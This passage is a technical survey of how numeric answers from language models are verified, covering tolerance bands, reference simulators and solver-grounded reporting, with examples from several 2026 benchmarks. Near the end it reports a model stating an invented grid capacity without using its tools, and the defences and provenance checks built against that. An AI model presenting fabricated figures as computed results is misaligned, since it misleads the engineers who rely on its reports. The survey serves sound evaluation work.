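Let *a* be the model's answer and *r* the reference. An absolute tolerance α accepts the answer if

|*a* − *r*| ≤ α

and a relative tolerance ρ accepts it if

|*a* − *r*| ≤ ρ · |*r*|

A combined rule often uses whichever limit is more lenient:

|*a* − *r*| ≤ max(α, ρ · |*r*|)

Python's `math.isclose` works in roughly this way, while `isclose` in the numerical library NumPy adds the two limits together.

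A relative tolerance becomes too lenient for large whole numbers. If the reference is *r* and the answer is one too high, the relative error is 1/*r*, so a tolerance of 0.0001 accepts the answer whenever *r* is 10,000 or more. It accepts 10,001 when the reference is 10,000, but rejects 9,000 when the reference is 8,999. In Xin's audit, the three-step program rejected all 1,081 off-by-one answers with a reference below 10,000 and accepted all 206 with a larger one. The overall false-accept rate on this test, 16.0%, mostly reflects how many large numbers were in the sample. An error of one part in 10,000 is harmless in a measured length but makes a count wrong, so the verifier should require an exact match when the reference is a count.

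An absolute tolerance has the opposite fault and is too lenient for small numbers. Düzkar accepted answers within 2% or within 0.5, whichever was more lenient, so the absolute limit applied to every reference value below 25 (0.5/0.02). For an enthalpy of 2,586 kJ/kg, the rule allows an error of about 52 kJ/kg, or 2%. For an efficiency of 0.40, it would accept anything from −0.10 to 0.90. Düzkar noticed the rule passing errors of more than 20% on quantities between 0 and 1, and changed the limit to 0.02 for efficiencies and similar ratios.

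The correction covers ratios but not every small number. One example question asks for the specific volume of water at high pressure, which is 0.005994 cubic metres per kilogram. Under the published rule, an answer of 0.5 would pass, although it is more than 80 times too large.

Whether an answer passes an absolute limit also depends on the unit. At the service desk, an answer of 24 minutes instead of 30 differs from the reference by 6 and fails Düzkar's original rule. In hours, the same answer is 0.4 instead of 0.5, a difference of 0.1, and it passes. An absolute tolerance therefore needs a unit, and the program has to convert the answer to that unit before checking it.

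If the reference is zero, a relative tolerance accepts only an exact zero, and a program that computes the error as a fraction divides by zero. This happens at the service desk if a question asks how much the mean time changes when the clerk starts calling the latest arrival first. The correct change is 0 minutes, and a model that reports 0.01 because of rounding should pass. Ran and colleagues switch to an absolute limit in such cases and accept anything within 0.05 of zero. Tong and colleagues put a small constant δ in the denominator:

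error = |*a* − *r*| ÷ max(|*r*|, δ)

This prevents division by zero but can still be very strict. If δ is 0.001, for example, an answer must be within 0.0001 of zero to stay under a 10% limit.

### Choosing a band

The tolerance band has to be wider than the differences between correct answers and narrower than the smallest mistake it should catch. Correct answers differ because people round intermediate results, use 3.14 for π, or read a value from a table by slightly different methods. If a mistake changes the answer by less than these differences, no band can separate the two, and the question's author has to change the question. The author can make the mistake's effect larger, require more digits, or ask for the intermediate step as a separate answer.

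For some of their questions, Ran and colleagues changed one condition in each of 67 textbook problems so that the familiar method no longer applied. They computed the wrong answer that the familiar method would give and kept a problem only if that answer was far from the correct one. The differences ranged from 13% to 880%, with a median of 65%, so a 5% tolerance could always separate the two answers.

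The lower limit on a tolerance is harder to find for measured data, because competent analysts can use different algorithms and get different numbers. For *SpatialBench*, a benchmark of biological data analysis, Workman, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked with scientists to select results that hold under any reasonable choice of method, and dropped problems they could not grade robustly. They then set an absolute tolerance for each numeric question, such as 0.1 for one about cell clusters and 3,892 for one about filtering cells. Setting these tolerances takes expert time for every question, and a reader can't judge how wide they are without knowing the reference values.

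### MedPhysBench: checking the reference answers

Nusrat's *MedPhysBench* uses ten programs to generate questions, each for one kind of calculation, such as calibrating a radiotherapy beam or finding the thickness of concrete needed to shield a treatment room. Each program draws a clinical scenario at random and rounds every input to the precision printed in the question. Code that implements the professional protocol then calculates the reference answer from the printed values, so the model and the code work from the same numbers. In October 2026, twelve models answered the questions without tools and scored between 33.3% and 100.0%. Four scored at least 99.3%.

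Nusrat worked with an AI coding assistant to write a second implementation from the benchmark's specification and the printed questions, without consulting the first implementation's solving code. The two implementations agreed to within 1.3 parts in 10¹⁵ on 60,000 questions. During this work, five questions turned out to allow more than one defensible method, and Nusrat rewrote them before the tests.

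Both implementations rest on the same specification, so they would share any mistake in it. Nusrat found one after the tests, when comparing the hardest shielding questions with NCRP Report 151, the standard report on shielding. The walls in these questions have to stop both leakage from the machine and radiation scattered by the patient. If the two require similar thicknesses, the rule in the report is to add a layer thick enough to halve the leakage radiation. The rule in the questions was instead to calculate that layer for whichever radiation needed the thicker wall. Nusrat had introduced this rule while rewriting one of the five ambiguous questions. It changed the answer by more than the 1% band in 2 of the 20 hardest shielding calculations in the test.

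The same questions also left out the use factor, the fraction of the workload for which the beam points in a given direction. The reference code set it to 1, as one of the report's equations does. The report's worked examples for a scattering angle of 30° use 1/4, which makes the wall 4.8% to 27.9% thinner. Four of the 20 test calculations used that angle. Widening the tolerance band to cover such a difference would make the check almost useless, so the question has to include the factor.

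Of the answers the grader marked wrong, twelve from six models had followed the report on one of these points. Nusrat kept the original grading and published the effect of the faults. Accepting the twelve answers would raise Gemini 4 Argon from 99.5% to 100.0% without changing which models differ significantly. The faults matter little for the benchmark as a whole, but they account for four of the nine apparent errors recorded for the four best models.

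Nusrat could check the specification against published examples or tables for only four of the ten generators, and only in part. The other generators may have similar faults, because nobody has yet compared their questions with the source documents as closely.

### MedPhysBench: the bands and 97 named mistakes

The medical protocols don't specify how closely a hand calculation must match an exact answer, so Nusrat based the tolerance bands on how much rounding can change an answer. For 300 questions from each generator and level of difficulty, a program changed every decimal input at random by up to 0.05%. It repeated this 20 times per question and recorded the largest change in the answer. Nusrat took the 99th percentile of these changes, added the rounding of the final answer, and chose the tightest of five bands (0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 5%) that covered the total.

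The resulting tolerance was 1% for most generators, 0.5% for beam calibration and 2% for radioactive decay. Nusrat also widened the tolerance from 1% to 2% for the dose from a radioactive source placed inside the body. In the hardest of these questions, the model has to calculate several distances itself, and rounding them can change the dose by up to 1.0%.

Nusrat tested the edges of the tolerance bands. The grader accepted all 9,000 answers moved by 0.9 of the band and rejected all 9,000 moved by 1.1 times the band. This confirms that the code applies the bands as intended, but it can't show whether they are narrow enough to catch mistakes.

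To find that out, Nusrat listed 97 mistakes that a physicist could make and wrote a function for each that computes the resulting wrong answer. Many of the mistakes are possible at more than one level of difficulty, so there are 180 combinations of mistake and level. For each combination, Nusrat generated 500 wrong answers and counted how many fell outside the band. The table gives some of the results for the hardest level.

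| Mistake | Calculation | Band | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit slip that makes the dose 100 times too large | Beam calibration | 0.5% | 100% |
| Reference temperature of 20 °C instead of 22 °C | Beam calibration | 0.5% | 100% |
| No correction for charge lost in the measuring chamber | Beam calibration | 0.5% | 70% |
| Formula for a continuous beam used for a pulsed one | Beam calibration | 0.5% | 44% |
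| No correction for the electrometer | Beam calibration | 0.5% | 0% |
| No correction for the polarity of the chamber | Beam calibration | 0.5% | 0% |
| No inverse-square correction for distance | Machine setting for a treatment | 1% | 100% |
| Depth table read at the wrong field size | Machine setting for a treatment | 1% | 35% |
| No factor for scatter within the patient | Machine setting for a treatment | 1% | 10% |

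The rejection rate depends on the size of the mistake relative to the band. In 146 of the 180 combinations, the median effect was at least twice the band, and the grader rejected between 71% and 100% of the wrong answers. In 26 combinations, the median effect was smaller than the band, and the grader rejected at most 48%. In one published question, the protocol requires an electrometer correction of 0.9984, but leaving it out changes the dose by only 0.16%, well within the 0.5% band. Mistakes can also cancel out, as two did in GPT-6 Luna's beam calibrations, leaving the answer inside the band.

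These rates describe what the grader can detect, and models may make some of the mistakes often and others never. Claude Sonnet 5.5 left out the inverse-square correction in 19 of 20 test calculations. This raises the machine setting by 3.0% to 6.5%, depending on the beam energy, so a patient would receive that much more radiation than prescribed. The 1% band catches all of these errors, but a 5% band would pass the smaller ones, such as a published example in which the setting comes out as 317.0 instead of 307.7.

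Nusrat then asked models to check a colleague's result for the same mistake, using 20 further sets of inputs. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon rejected all 20 wrong results. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 6 of them, although it had included the correction in all 20 of its own calculations. Claude Sonnet 5.5 accepted all 20 and objected to 19 of the 20 correct results. A program with a 1% tolerance rejects all 20 wrong results because each is at least 3.0% too high, but the program is given the reference answer, which the models had to work out.

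A tolerance band can also be too wide for the range of possible answers. The output of a calibrated beam varies so little that giving the same answer every time passed 29% of the hardest calibration questions, so a model that scores 30% on them may not be calculating anything. For every other kind of question, the best constant answer passed at most 8%.

### A 5% rule, partial credit and graded rewards

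Ran and colleagues use a single band of 5% for all 436 of their problems, which come from textbooks on atmospheric science. Some quantities have several acceptable values, for example because textbooks use different sign conventions. An answer passes if it is close enough to any of them:

min over accepted values *e* of |*a* − *e*| ÷ |*e*| ≤ 0.05

A problem can ask for up to fourteen quantities, and the model has to get all of them right.

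They graded six models on 670 questions from another benchmark with bands of 5%, 10% and 20% to see how much the width of the band matters. Widening the band from 5% to 20% raised accuracy by only 1.9 to 3.4 percentage points, so most wrong answers were far from the reference. The test did not cover bands below 5%, and some of the answers accepted at 5% may contain mistakes like the missing inverse-square correction. Faults in the answer key had a larger effect. Ran and colleagues found them in 19 of the 67 templates behind these questions, and removing those templates raised accuracy by 6 to 18 points.

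Multiple-choice questions need no tolerance, but they test an easier skill. On the same 670 questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the right option 94.5% of the time but computed the right value only 60.0% of the time. Even with a correction for guessing and a 20% tolerance for computed answers, the six models scored 20 to 39 points higher when they could choose. With the faulty templates removed, the gap was still 12 to 27 points. In some responses, the model reaches the right option by computing a value that is far off, noting that it is not among the options, and picking the nearest one.

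A single cut-off treats an answer just outside the band like one that is wrong by a factor of ten. Tong and colleagues give partial credit instead:

| Relative error | Credit |
|---|---|
| up to 1% | 1.0 |
| over 1%, up to 5% | 0.9 |
| over 5%, up to 10% | 0.7 |
| over 10% | 0 |

Tolerance-aware scoring raised the score of models that answered directly by 16.18 percentage points over exact matching, and that of agents whose answers had been checked with tools by 5.59 points. Confusions of unit or magnitude, which receive no credit under the rules on units, made up 23% of all errors. Partial credit makes an average harder to interpret, because a score of 0.9 can mean that every answer was 3% off, or that nine answers in ten were right and the tenth received no credit.

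Training can use a smoother scale. Cai, Utkarsh and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics*, trained models to write programs that solve partial differential equations, which describe processes such as heat flow and waves. No single error limit suits every equation and grid, so they treat the tolerance as uncertain. The reward is the probability that a randomly drawn tolerance is at least as large as the error. If the tolerance follows an exponential distribution with mean *T*, this becomes

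reward = P(tolerance ≥ error) = exp(−error ÷ *T*)

With their value of 0.05 for *T*, an error of 1% earns 0.82, an error of 5% earns 0.37, and an error of 20% earns 0.02. The full reward multiplies this score by a factor that measures how well the solution satisfies the equation, and it is zero if the program crashes or returns output of the wrong shape.

Graded rewards help when every answer in a group falls outside the tolerance. Suppose four answers have errors of 2%, 5%, 10% and 20%. A 1% band gives all of them 0, so the model learns nothing from them under group relative policy optimisation. The graded rewards are 0.67, 0.37, 0.14 and 0.02, which give weights of about +1.49, +0.28, −0.65 and −1.12, so the model learns to prefer the smaller errors. But if the 2% error comes from a systematic mistake, training makes that mistake more likely, at least until the model produces a correct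 answer that earns more.

Cai and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without the accuracy reward. Without it, the model was rewarded only for programs that ran and returned finite numbers in the right shape. They counted a program as successful if its error was at most 1%. The accuracy reward raised the success rate of single attempts from 0.58 to 0.71 on the kinds of equation used in training and from 0.03 to 0.10 on new kinds. The experiment shows that rewarding accuracy helps, but not whether a graded reward works better than a 1% cut-off.

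### Waiting time reported as total time

Suppose a model is asked for the mean total time at the service desk and reports only the wait before service. With 8 arrivals an hour, it answers 24 minutes instead of 30, which is 20% too low. With 9.8 arrivals an hour, the mean total time is 1/(10 − 9.8), or 5 hours, and the wait is 4.9 hours, so the same mistake makes the answer only 2% too low.

In both cases the model has left out the mean service time of 6 minutes. As a share of the total time, this is

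(1/μ) ÷ (1/(μ − λ)) = (μ − λ)/μ = 1 − λ/μ

where λ is again the arrival rate and μ the service rate. The relative error therefore equals the share of time in which the clerk is idle, and it shrinks as the desk gets busier. The rules above treat the two answers as follows.

| Rule | 24 minutes for 30 | 4.9 hours for 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% band | reject | reject |
| 5% band | reject | accept |
| Partial credit, as in *WirelessBench* | 0 | 0.9 |
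| Graded reward with *T* = 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| Absolute band of 1 minute | reject | reject |

The 1% band catches the mistake here but would miss it above 9.9 arrivals an hour. The absolute band catches it at any arrival rate, because the difference is always 6 minutes. A band this narrow is practical only because the formula gives the exact reference value; a simulated reference would have its own error. Adding a 5% band and accepting whichever limit is more lenient would let the mistake through, since 5% of 5 hours is 15 minutes, which is more than the 6-minute difference.

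The question writer can also keep the arrival rate below 9.5 an hour, where the mistake exceeds 5%. Or the schema could have separate fields for the waiting time and the total time. The program can then compare each answer with its own reference and check that the two answers differ by 6 minutes.

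## Reference simulators: where the correct value comes from

A numeric check compares the model's answer with a reference value, so an error in the reference leads to wrong verdicts. For the service desk, the reference value of 30 minutes comes from a formula. Many systems are too complicated for a formula, so a program called a reference simulator has to compute the value from the inputs in the question. The table lists the common sources of reference values, the assumptions behind each, and the error that remains even if those assumptions hold.

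| Source | Example | Assumption | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed formula | Mean time at the service desk | The formula's conditions hold, such as random arrivals at a steady rate | Rounding |
| Code for a published standard | Thickness of a shielding wall | The standard applies, and the code follows it correctly | Rounding |
| Numerical solver | Heat flow through a machine part | The problem has one stable solution, and finer grids approach it | Grid error, which shrinks as the grid gets finer |
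| Physics engine | Blocks, ropes and pulleys | Bodies, joints and contacts behave as the engine models them | Time-step error, often worst at collisions |
| Random simulation | Customers passing through a queue | The random draws follow the right distributions | Sampling error, which shrinks slowly as the run gets longer |

The last column leaves out any mismatch between the model and the real system. Yang (2026), in *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation*, reports that when experts simulated methane ignition with Cantera, a widely used program, the results differed from laboratory measurements by 3.8% on average. A 1% band around the simulated value could therefore reject the measured one.

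If a question states that customers arrive at random and service times are exponential, it is about the model, and 30 minutes is correct by definition. Answers are also correct by definition in *CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, 2026), which writes causal models as Python programs and runs them to answer what-if questions. If the question is about a real desk and clerk, someone also has to compare the model with data.

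### Numerical solvers

A solver for heat flow can't calculate the temperature at infinitely many points, so it uses a grid of points and a series of short time steps. Yang sets out four conditions under which a program can guarantee the accuracy of such a result. The problem needs a complete description. Its solution must exist, be unique and change only slightly when the inputs do. The computed values must approach that solution as the grid gets finer. Finally, there must be a way to calculate an upper limit on the remaining error. This condition is separate because a result can be accurate even if no one can prove it.

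Running the solver again on a finer grid gives a quick estimate of the error. For many methods, the error is proportional to the square of the grid spacing *h*:

computed value ≈ true value + *C* · *h*²

Halving the spacing then cuts the error to a quarter, so the difference between the two results is three times the error of the finer one. If a solver gives 30.4 on the coarse grid and 30.1 on the fine one, the fine result is about 0.1 too high. That error is well within a 5% tolerance but is a third of a 1% tolerance.

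This estimate fails if the solver isn't converging, and a wrong result can look as smooth as a right one. Yang tested automatic checks for the four conditions on simulation code written by language models. Twelve outside scientists supplied 72 problems from their own research. The system solved 64 of them (89%) with the checks, compared with 53% without. Most of the few wrong results that the checks missed in Yang's tests were near bifurcations, where a tiny change in the inputs switches the system from one behaviour to another, such as when a loaded column starts to buckle. A question set near such a point is poorly suited to a numeric check, because correct methods can give very different values.

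Yang developed the system at a company, although an independent coordinator collected all 72 problems before anyone ran them. The guarantee also depends on the description of the problem, which a language model writes too. If that description is wrong, the solver can solve the wrong equations very accurately.

### How long to simulate the queue

If there were no formula for the service desk, a program could draw random arrival and service times, simulate customers passing through the queue and average their times in the system. Each run would give a slightly different average, and the standard error is the typical distance between such an average and the true mean. If the customers' times were independent, the standard error for *n* customers would be 30/√*n* minutes, because the standard deviation of individual times in this model equals their mean, which is 30 minutes.

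But customers who arrive close together face the same long or short line, so their times are related and each adds less information. For a long run of this queue, the standard error is

(*T*/√*n*) · √(1 + 4ρ/(1 − ρ)²)

where *T* is the mean time in the system and ρ is the share of time in which the clerk is busy. With ρ = 0.8, the second factor is 9, so the standard error is 270/√*n* minutes. At 9.8 arrivals an hour, the factor is 99.

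Suppose a verifier uses the simulated average as its reference and accepts answers within 1%, or about 0.3 minutes. The table shows how often it would reject the exact answer, 30, and how often it would accept 30.5, which is 1.7% too high.

| Customers simulated | Standard error (minutes) | 30 rejected | 30.5 accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.85 | 73% | 24% |
| 1 million | 0.27 | 27% | 23% |
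| 10 million | 0.09 | under 0.1% | 1% |
| 100 million | 0.03 | almost never | almost never |

With a million customers, the standard error is smaller than a 1% tolerance, but the verifier still rejects the exact answer more than a quarter of the time. The standard error has to be much smaller than the tolerance, partly because rounding in a correct answer also takes up part of it. Keeping the standard error to a tenth of the tolerance requires 81 million customers at 1% and about 3 million at 5%.

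Fixing the random seed, the number that determines the sequence of random draws, makes the verifier repeatable but not more accurate. The sampling error is the same on every run, so a correct answer that fails once will always fail. Starting the simulated desk with nobody in line also adds error, because the first customers have unusually short waits. This lowers the average over *n* customers by about 600/*n* minutes. For 1,000 customers that is 0.6 minutes, or 2%, so the program should discard the opening stretch or run for much longer. Comparing two versions of the desk can take fewer customers if both runs use the same random arrivals.

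### Sim2Reason: physics questions from random scenes

A physics engine can produce reference answers in bulk. *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators* (Prabhudesai, Satpathy and colleagues, 2026) uses one to train language models on mechanics. The method, Sim2Reason, starts with a program that assembles random scenes from ready-made parts, such as a mass hanging from a movable pulley. Rules determine which parts can connect. For example, a block can rest on a wedge, but not the other way round. The program varies quantities that affect the motion, such as masses, and leaves out those that usually don't, such as the length of a pulley's string.

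The engine, MuJoCo, then calculates the motion in small time steps and records quantities such as velocity, acceleration and string tension. Some scenes go wrong partway through, for example when a block hits a pulley or slides off its plane. To find such events, the program looks at the acceleration readings *a*ᵢ in a short window starting at time *t*, and cuts the recording there if

max |*a*ᵢ − μₜ| ≥ 5σₜ

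where μₜ and σₜ are the mean and standard deviation of the readings in the window. A sudden jolt stands out from steady motion and triggers the cut. The length of the window matters too, because a single spike can be five standard deviations from the mean only if the window holds more than 25 readings.

Next, the program picks a body, a quantity and a moment at random and fills in a question template. Numeric questions ask for a recorded value, such as the velocity of block A after 3 seconds. Reverse questions give that value and ask for a missing input, such as the mass of the block. Symbolic questions replace the numbers with letters. In training, an answer within 5% of the recorded value gets a reward and any other answer gets none. The tolerance allows for the engine's numerical error.

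Some questions have the same answer in a simpler scene. If a block sits on a movable wedge, a model might treat the two as one body with their combined mass and still get the right number. Rewarding this would teach the model to ignore parts of the problem. For each question, the program creates simplified versions of the scene by removing one part or locking a joint. It runs MuJoCo on each version and drops the question if any of them leaves the answer unchanged. This removes about 15% of the questions. The filter could still miss some cases unless it counts an answer as unchanged whenever it is within the reward's 5% tolerance, because a model that solved a simplified scene and was off by 3% would still be rewarded.

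Prabhudesai and colleagues trained five models on numeric questions from the simulator, using no real physics problems. They then tested the models on 77 mechanics problems from the International Physics Olympiad and on new questions from the simulator. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after training.

| Model | Olympiad: before | Olympiad: after | Simulator questions: before | Simulator questions: after |
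|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.7 | 13.2 | 4.8 | 12.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.7 | 15.1 | 7.7 | 16.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.1 | 20.5 | 7.0 | 17.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19.8 | 25.2 | 8.9 | 21.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | 35.6 | 40.0 | 14.8 | 17.4 |

Every model improved on the Olympiad problems, and the smallest improved most. Each model gained between three and six correct answers out of 77. The 32-billion-parameter model's score on JEEBench mechanics questions, which come from an Indian entrance examination, also rose from 34.4% to 52.3%.

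Since people worked out the Olympiad answers without MuJoCo, the improvement suggests that the simulator's answers are mostly right. The evidence is weak, though, because other training also helps. Training on 17,000 mathematics problems raised the 3-billion-parameter model's score on the Olympiad problems to 10.0%, a gain more than half as large as the one from the simulator.

The same model scored 7.1% when trained on unfiltered simulator questions and 13.2% when trained on filtered ones. This is a surprisingly large effect for removing 15% of the questions. But the result comes from one small model, and the difference is fewer than five Olympiad problems, so the experiment needs repeating on larger models and test sets.

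### Checking the reference

Suppose the author of the service-desk question uses the formula for waiting time, λ/(μ(μ − λ)), when the question asks for total time. The reference value is then 24 minutes instead of 30. Working an extreme case by hand would expose the mistake. With almost no arrivals, a customer should spend about 6 minutes at the desk, all of it being served, but this formula gives almost 0. Checking the code against a textbook example would also help, provided the example asks for the same quantity.

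A second implementation of the simulator would not reveal a mistake in the formula if its author started from the same formula. Similarly, both implementations of MedPhysBench shared an error in their specification.

Substituting the answer back into the problem avoids the formula altogether. If the mean time is *T* minutes, a new customer finds 8*T*/60 people at the desk on average. Serving them and the newcomer takes 6 minutes each, so

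*T* = 6 · (8*T*/60 + 1) = 0.8*T* + 6

With 30 on the left, the right-hand side is also 30. With 24 on the left, the right-hand side is 25.2, so 24 can't be the answer.

The K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models required this kind of substitution in *K2-Horizon* (2026), its report on a family of open language models. A coding agent built 9,220 scientific tasks for training, each with a reference solution and a verifier. The team measured each task's difficulty by having a model attempt it four times. If all four attempts failed, the task could be usefully hard, or its verifier could be broken. When a task only appeared hard, the leading cause was a mistake shared by its reference solution and verifier, which the team calls a concordant bug.

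In the service-desk example, a concordant bug would arise if the reference solution and the verifier both used the waiting-time formula, which leaves out the service time. Both would give 24 instead of 30, so the usual test of running one against the other would pass. The verifier would then reject the correct answer and reward models that leave out the service time, so training would reinforce the mistake. To prevent this, the K2 Team doesn't let the solution and the verifier share any code that derives the answer. A third program also substitutes the expected answer into the original problem, which protects correct answers from being rejected. To test for false accepts, the team submits empty, truncated and partly correct answers, all of which must score zero.

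*From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 defects that developers found in their own verifiers while building and auditing a set of tasks for coding agents, including 24 false rejects and 2 false accepts. In all but one case, they had first blamed the model. One submission passed every check after they renamed one output field, with no change to the calculations.

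They now also solve each case by the method given in the instructions and record the error. This shows whether a correct solution can meet the tolerance. Suppose the service-desk question tells the model to simulate 10,000 customers, while the verifier requires an answer within 1% of the formula's 30 minutes. The standard error of such a simulation is 2.7 minutes, so about nine in ten correct solutions would fail. Testing the verifier with the formula's answer wouldn't reveal the problem, because that answer is always exactly 30.

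Agreement among failing answers is another sign that the verifier may be wrong, and it prompted three of the developers' investigations. It isn't proof, because models can share a mistake. On one materials-science task in *K2-Horizon*, all four attempts divided by 1,000 instead of multiplying when they converted a quantity from GPa⁻¹ to TPa⁻¹. Independent substitution can distinguish a shared mistake from a faulty verifier, which counting matching answers can't do.

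### What real-world data can refute

A digital twin is a simulator of a particular real process, such as a patient's response to treatment. Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins*, call a twin correct if, for every possible series of actions, it gives the same distribution of outcomes as the real process would. Data recorded without running an experiment can't establish that a twin is correct, however much is collected, because each record shows only what happened after the action someone took, not what would have happened after another.

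Comparing simulated and recorded averages doesn't solve the problem. Doctors may give a drug mainly to the sickest patients, for reasons the records leave out. Patients who received the drug then do badly on average, so a simulator that correctly predicts the drug's effect on everyone won't match their records. A hidden influence on both the action and the outcome is called unmeasured confounding. The comparison is valid, apart from sampling error, if a randomised trial assigns the treatments.

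Even confounded records can show that a simulator is wrong, by a method that goes back to the economist Charles Manski. Suppose a share *p* of cases received the action of interest, with a mean outcome of *m*, and every outcome lies between *y*ₘᵢₙ and *y*ₘₐₓ. The other cases would have had some unknown outcome in that range. The mean outcome if everyone had received the action therefore lies between

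*p* · *m* + (1 − *p*) · *y*ₘᵢₙ and *p* · *m* + (1 − *p*) · *y*ₘₐₓ

Suppose a manager assigns a faster clerk to the service desk on 80% of days, perhaps the busiest ones. The mean time on those days is 20 minutes, and no day's mean ever exceeds 60. If the faster clerk worked every day, the overall mean would be between 0.8 · 20 + 0.2 · 0 = 16 minutes and 0.8 · 20 + 0.2 · 60 = 28 minutes. Sampling error aside, the records rule out a simulator that predicts 15 minutes. They neither rule out nor confirm one that predicts 20, because any value from 16 to 28 fits.

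The range is wide when few cases received the action, which is common for a series of treatments. Cornish and colleagues derived limits for smaller groups of patients, chosen partly by how their condition developed during treatment. A larger share of such a group may have received the same series of treatments, which narrows the range.

The study tested Pulse, an open-source simulator of human physiology, against the hospital records of 11,677 intensive-care patients with sepsis. It used 5% of the records to choose 1,442 hypotheses about the first four hours of treatment and the rest to test them, correcting for the large number of tests. The data refuted Pulse on 10 of 14 physiological quantities. For chloride in the blood, the study rejected 24 of 94 hypotheses, compared with 1 of 46 under the older limits. Pulse consistently gave values too low for chloride and skin temperature, and too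 high for sodium and glucose. Developers can use such results to find the faulty part of the simulator, and question writers can avoid those quantities.

A direct comparison with the records would have been misleading. For bicarbonate in the blood, the test refuted Pulse in one group but not in another, even though Pulse's averages were closer to the recorded ones in the first group. Pulse may still be wrong about the four quantities that survived the test, because the limits may have been too wide to expose its errors. The results also apply only to patients and conditions like those in the records.

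### Letting the solver compute the answer

If a program can compute the reference value, users often don't need the model's number. An engineer who wants to know how much load a power line can carry is better off with the solver's result. Benchmarks need the model's number to measure its performance, and training needs it to calculate the reward.

*LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a design rule for power systems. The language model interprets the request, chooses a tool and explains the result. A trusted tool does the calculation, and the system reports a number only if it came from such a tool and passed a set of checks. "Trusted" here means that the tool's assumptions are explicit and that a program can check its output, for example by testing whether the calculation converged and the voltages are within their limits, though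 the tool can still be wrong.

The model can still miscopy the result, so the rule also requires a comparison between the report and the tool's output. Rojas and colleagues define faithfulness as the share of reported numbers that match:

faithfulness = (1/*K*) · Σₖ 1[|*r*ₖ − *z*ₖ| ≤ εₖ]

*r*ₖ is one of the *K* numbers in the report, *z*ₖ is the tool's value for the same quantity and εₖ is the tolerance. The bracket counts as 1 if the two values are within εₖ of each other and 0 otherwise. The tolerances can be tight, such as one cent for a cost, because copying a number introduces only rounding error. If a check fails, the system should report the failure and withhold the numbers.

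In one test, a language model had to schedule electric car charging at a site with a 50-kilowatt limit. Models without a solver left 7.5 to 9.5 times as much of the requested energy undelivered as the version with a solver, and a model without a solver also broke the site limit. The version with the solver matched the best possible schedule, but it relies on the model to read the arrival times and energy needs from the request. If the model misreads 7 pm as 7 am, the solver returns the best schedule for the wrong arrival time, and every number in the report still matches the solver's output. To catch this error, the program would also have to compare the extracted inputs with the request.

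Accurate calculations don't guarantee a good decision. In one test, a system with access to a solver tried to repair power grids that broke their operating limits after a fault, and it fully repaired 17 of 39 cases. Some quantities also have no suitable solver. When models forecast wind power, a program could check that they returned 288 values within the turbine's range, but it could assess accuracy only once the actual measurements were available.

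*Grid-Mind* (Shamseldein, 2026) describes an AI agent that assesses whether a new power plant or large consumer can connect to a grid. During development, a user asked for the maximum load at one connection point of a standard test network. The model, DeepSeek-R1, answered about 127 megawatts without using its tools to calculate it. The search tool put the limit at 3.9 megawatts, about 33 times lower.

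The tool finds such a limit by testing the middle of a range with a full grid study, keeping the half that contains the limit, and repeating. By default it stops when the remaining range is narrower than 1 megawatt, which takes eight or nine steps from a starting range of 0 to 500 megawatts. The true limit could therefore be almost 1 megawatt above the reported 3.9, an error of about 25%. That doesn't change the verdict on 127, but using the result with a 5% tolerance band would require a finer search.

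Shamseldein added three defences. The first is an instruction to the model not to state grid values that didn't come from a tool. The second is a separate program that recognises questions about maximum capacity and sends them directly to the search tool, so the model can't guess. The third is a provenance check, which scans the finished reply for patterns such as a number followed by "MW". If it finds one and the model hasn't used a suitable tool in that turn, it adds a warning.

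This check would have flagged the 127 megawatts, but the number would have stayed in the reply. It also works on the whole turn and doesn't trace individual numbers, so if the model runs a calculation for one connection point and invents a value for another, the reply gets no warning. The patterns can also miss unusual wording. The number-by-number comparison that Rojas and colleagues propose would catch the invented value, since no tool output matches it.

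Shamseldein tested two models with and without the second and third defences, using eight capacity questions for each. Neither model invented a number in either condition, so the test can't show whether the defences prevent fabrication. Shamseldein also hasn't compared Grid-Mind's results on large, realistic grids with the reference studies that utilities use. The 3.9-megawatt figure is therefore only as accurate as the solver and its model of the test network.

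## Direction-of-effect tests for what-if claims

A what-if question asks how an outcome would differ if one stated thing changed. Often the person asking mainly wants the direction, such as whether a higher minimum wage would cost jobs. A direction-of-effect test checks only that part of the answer. A reference simulator computes the outcome before the change, *y*₀, and after it, *y*₁. The verifier then labels the difference, using a threshold δ:

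- "rises" if *y*₁ − *y*₀ > δ
- "falls" if *y*₁ − *y*₀ < −δ
- "stays the same" otherwise

It accepts the model's answer if the two labels match.

A numeric check can miss errors of direction when the change is small. If the clerk at the service desk serves 10.05 customers an hour instead of 10, the mean time falls from 30 minutes to 29.3. A 5% band around 29.3 accepts an answer of 30.5, even though that answer has the mean time rising when the clerk works faster.

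The idea goes back to CheckList, a method for testing language software that Ribeiro, Wu, Guestrin and Singh introduced in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020). Its directional expectation tests change an input in a way that should move the output in a known direction. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet addressed to an airline shouldn't make a program rate the tweet as more positive. These tests compare two outputs from the same program and need no reference answer, whereas the test described here compares a model's claim with a direction that a simulator computed.

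The question should state the threshold, δ. With δ set to one minute, the correct label for the 10.05-an-hour clerk is "stays the same", because the mean time falls by only 44 seconds. A model that isn't given the threshold will answer "falls", which is true, and the verifier will reject it. δ can be tiny if the reference comes from a formula, but it must be larger if the reference comes from a random simulation.

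### Reusing the same random draws

Two separate simulations of the desk differ partly because of the change and partly by chance. The variance of the difference between their averages is

Var(*y*₁ − *y*₀) = Var(*y*₁) + Var(*y*₀) − 2 · Cov(*y*₁, *y*₀)

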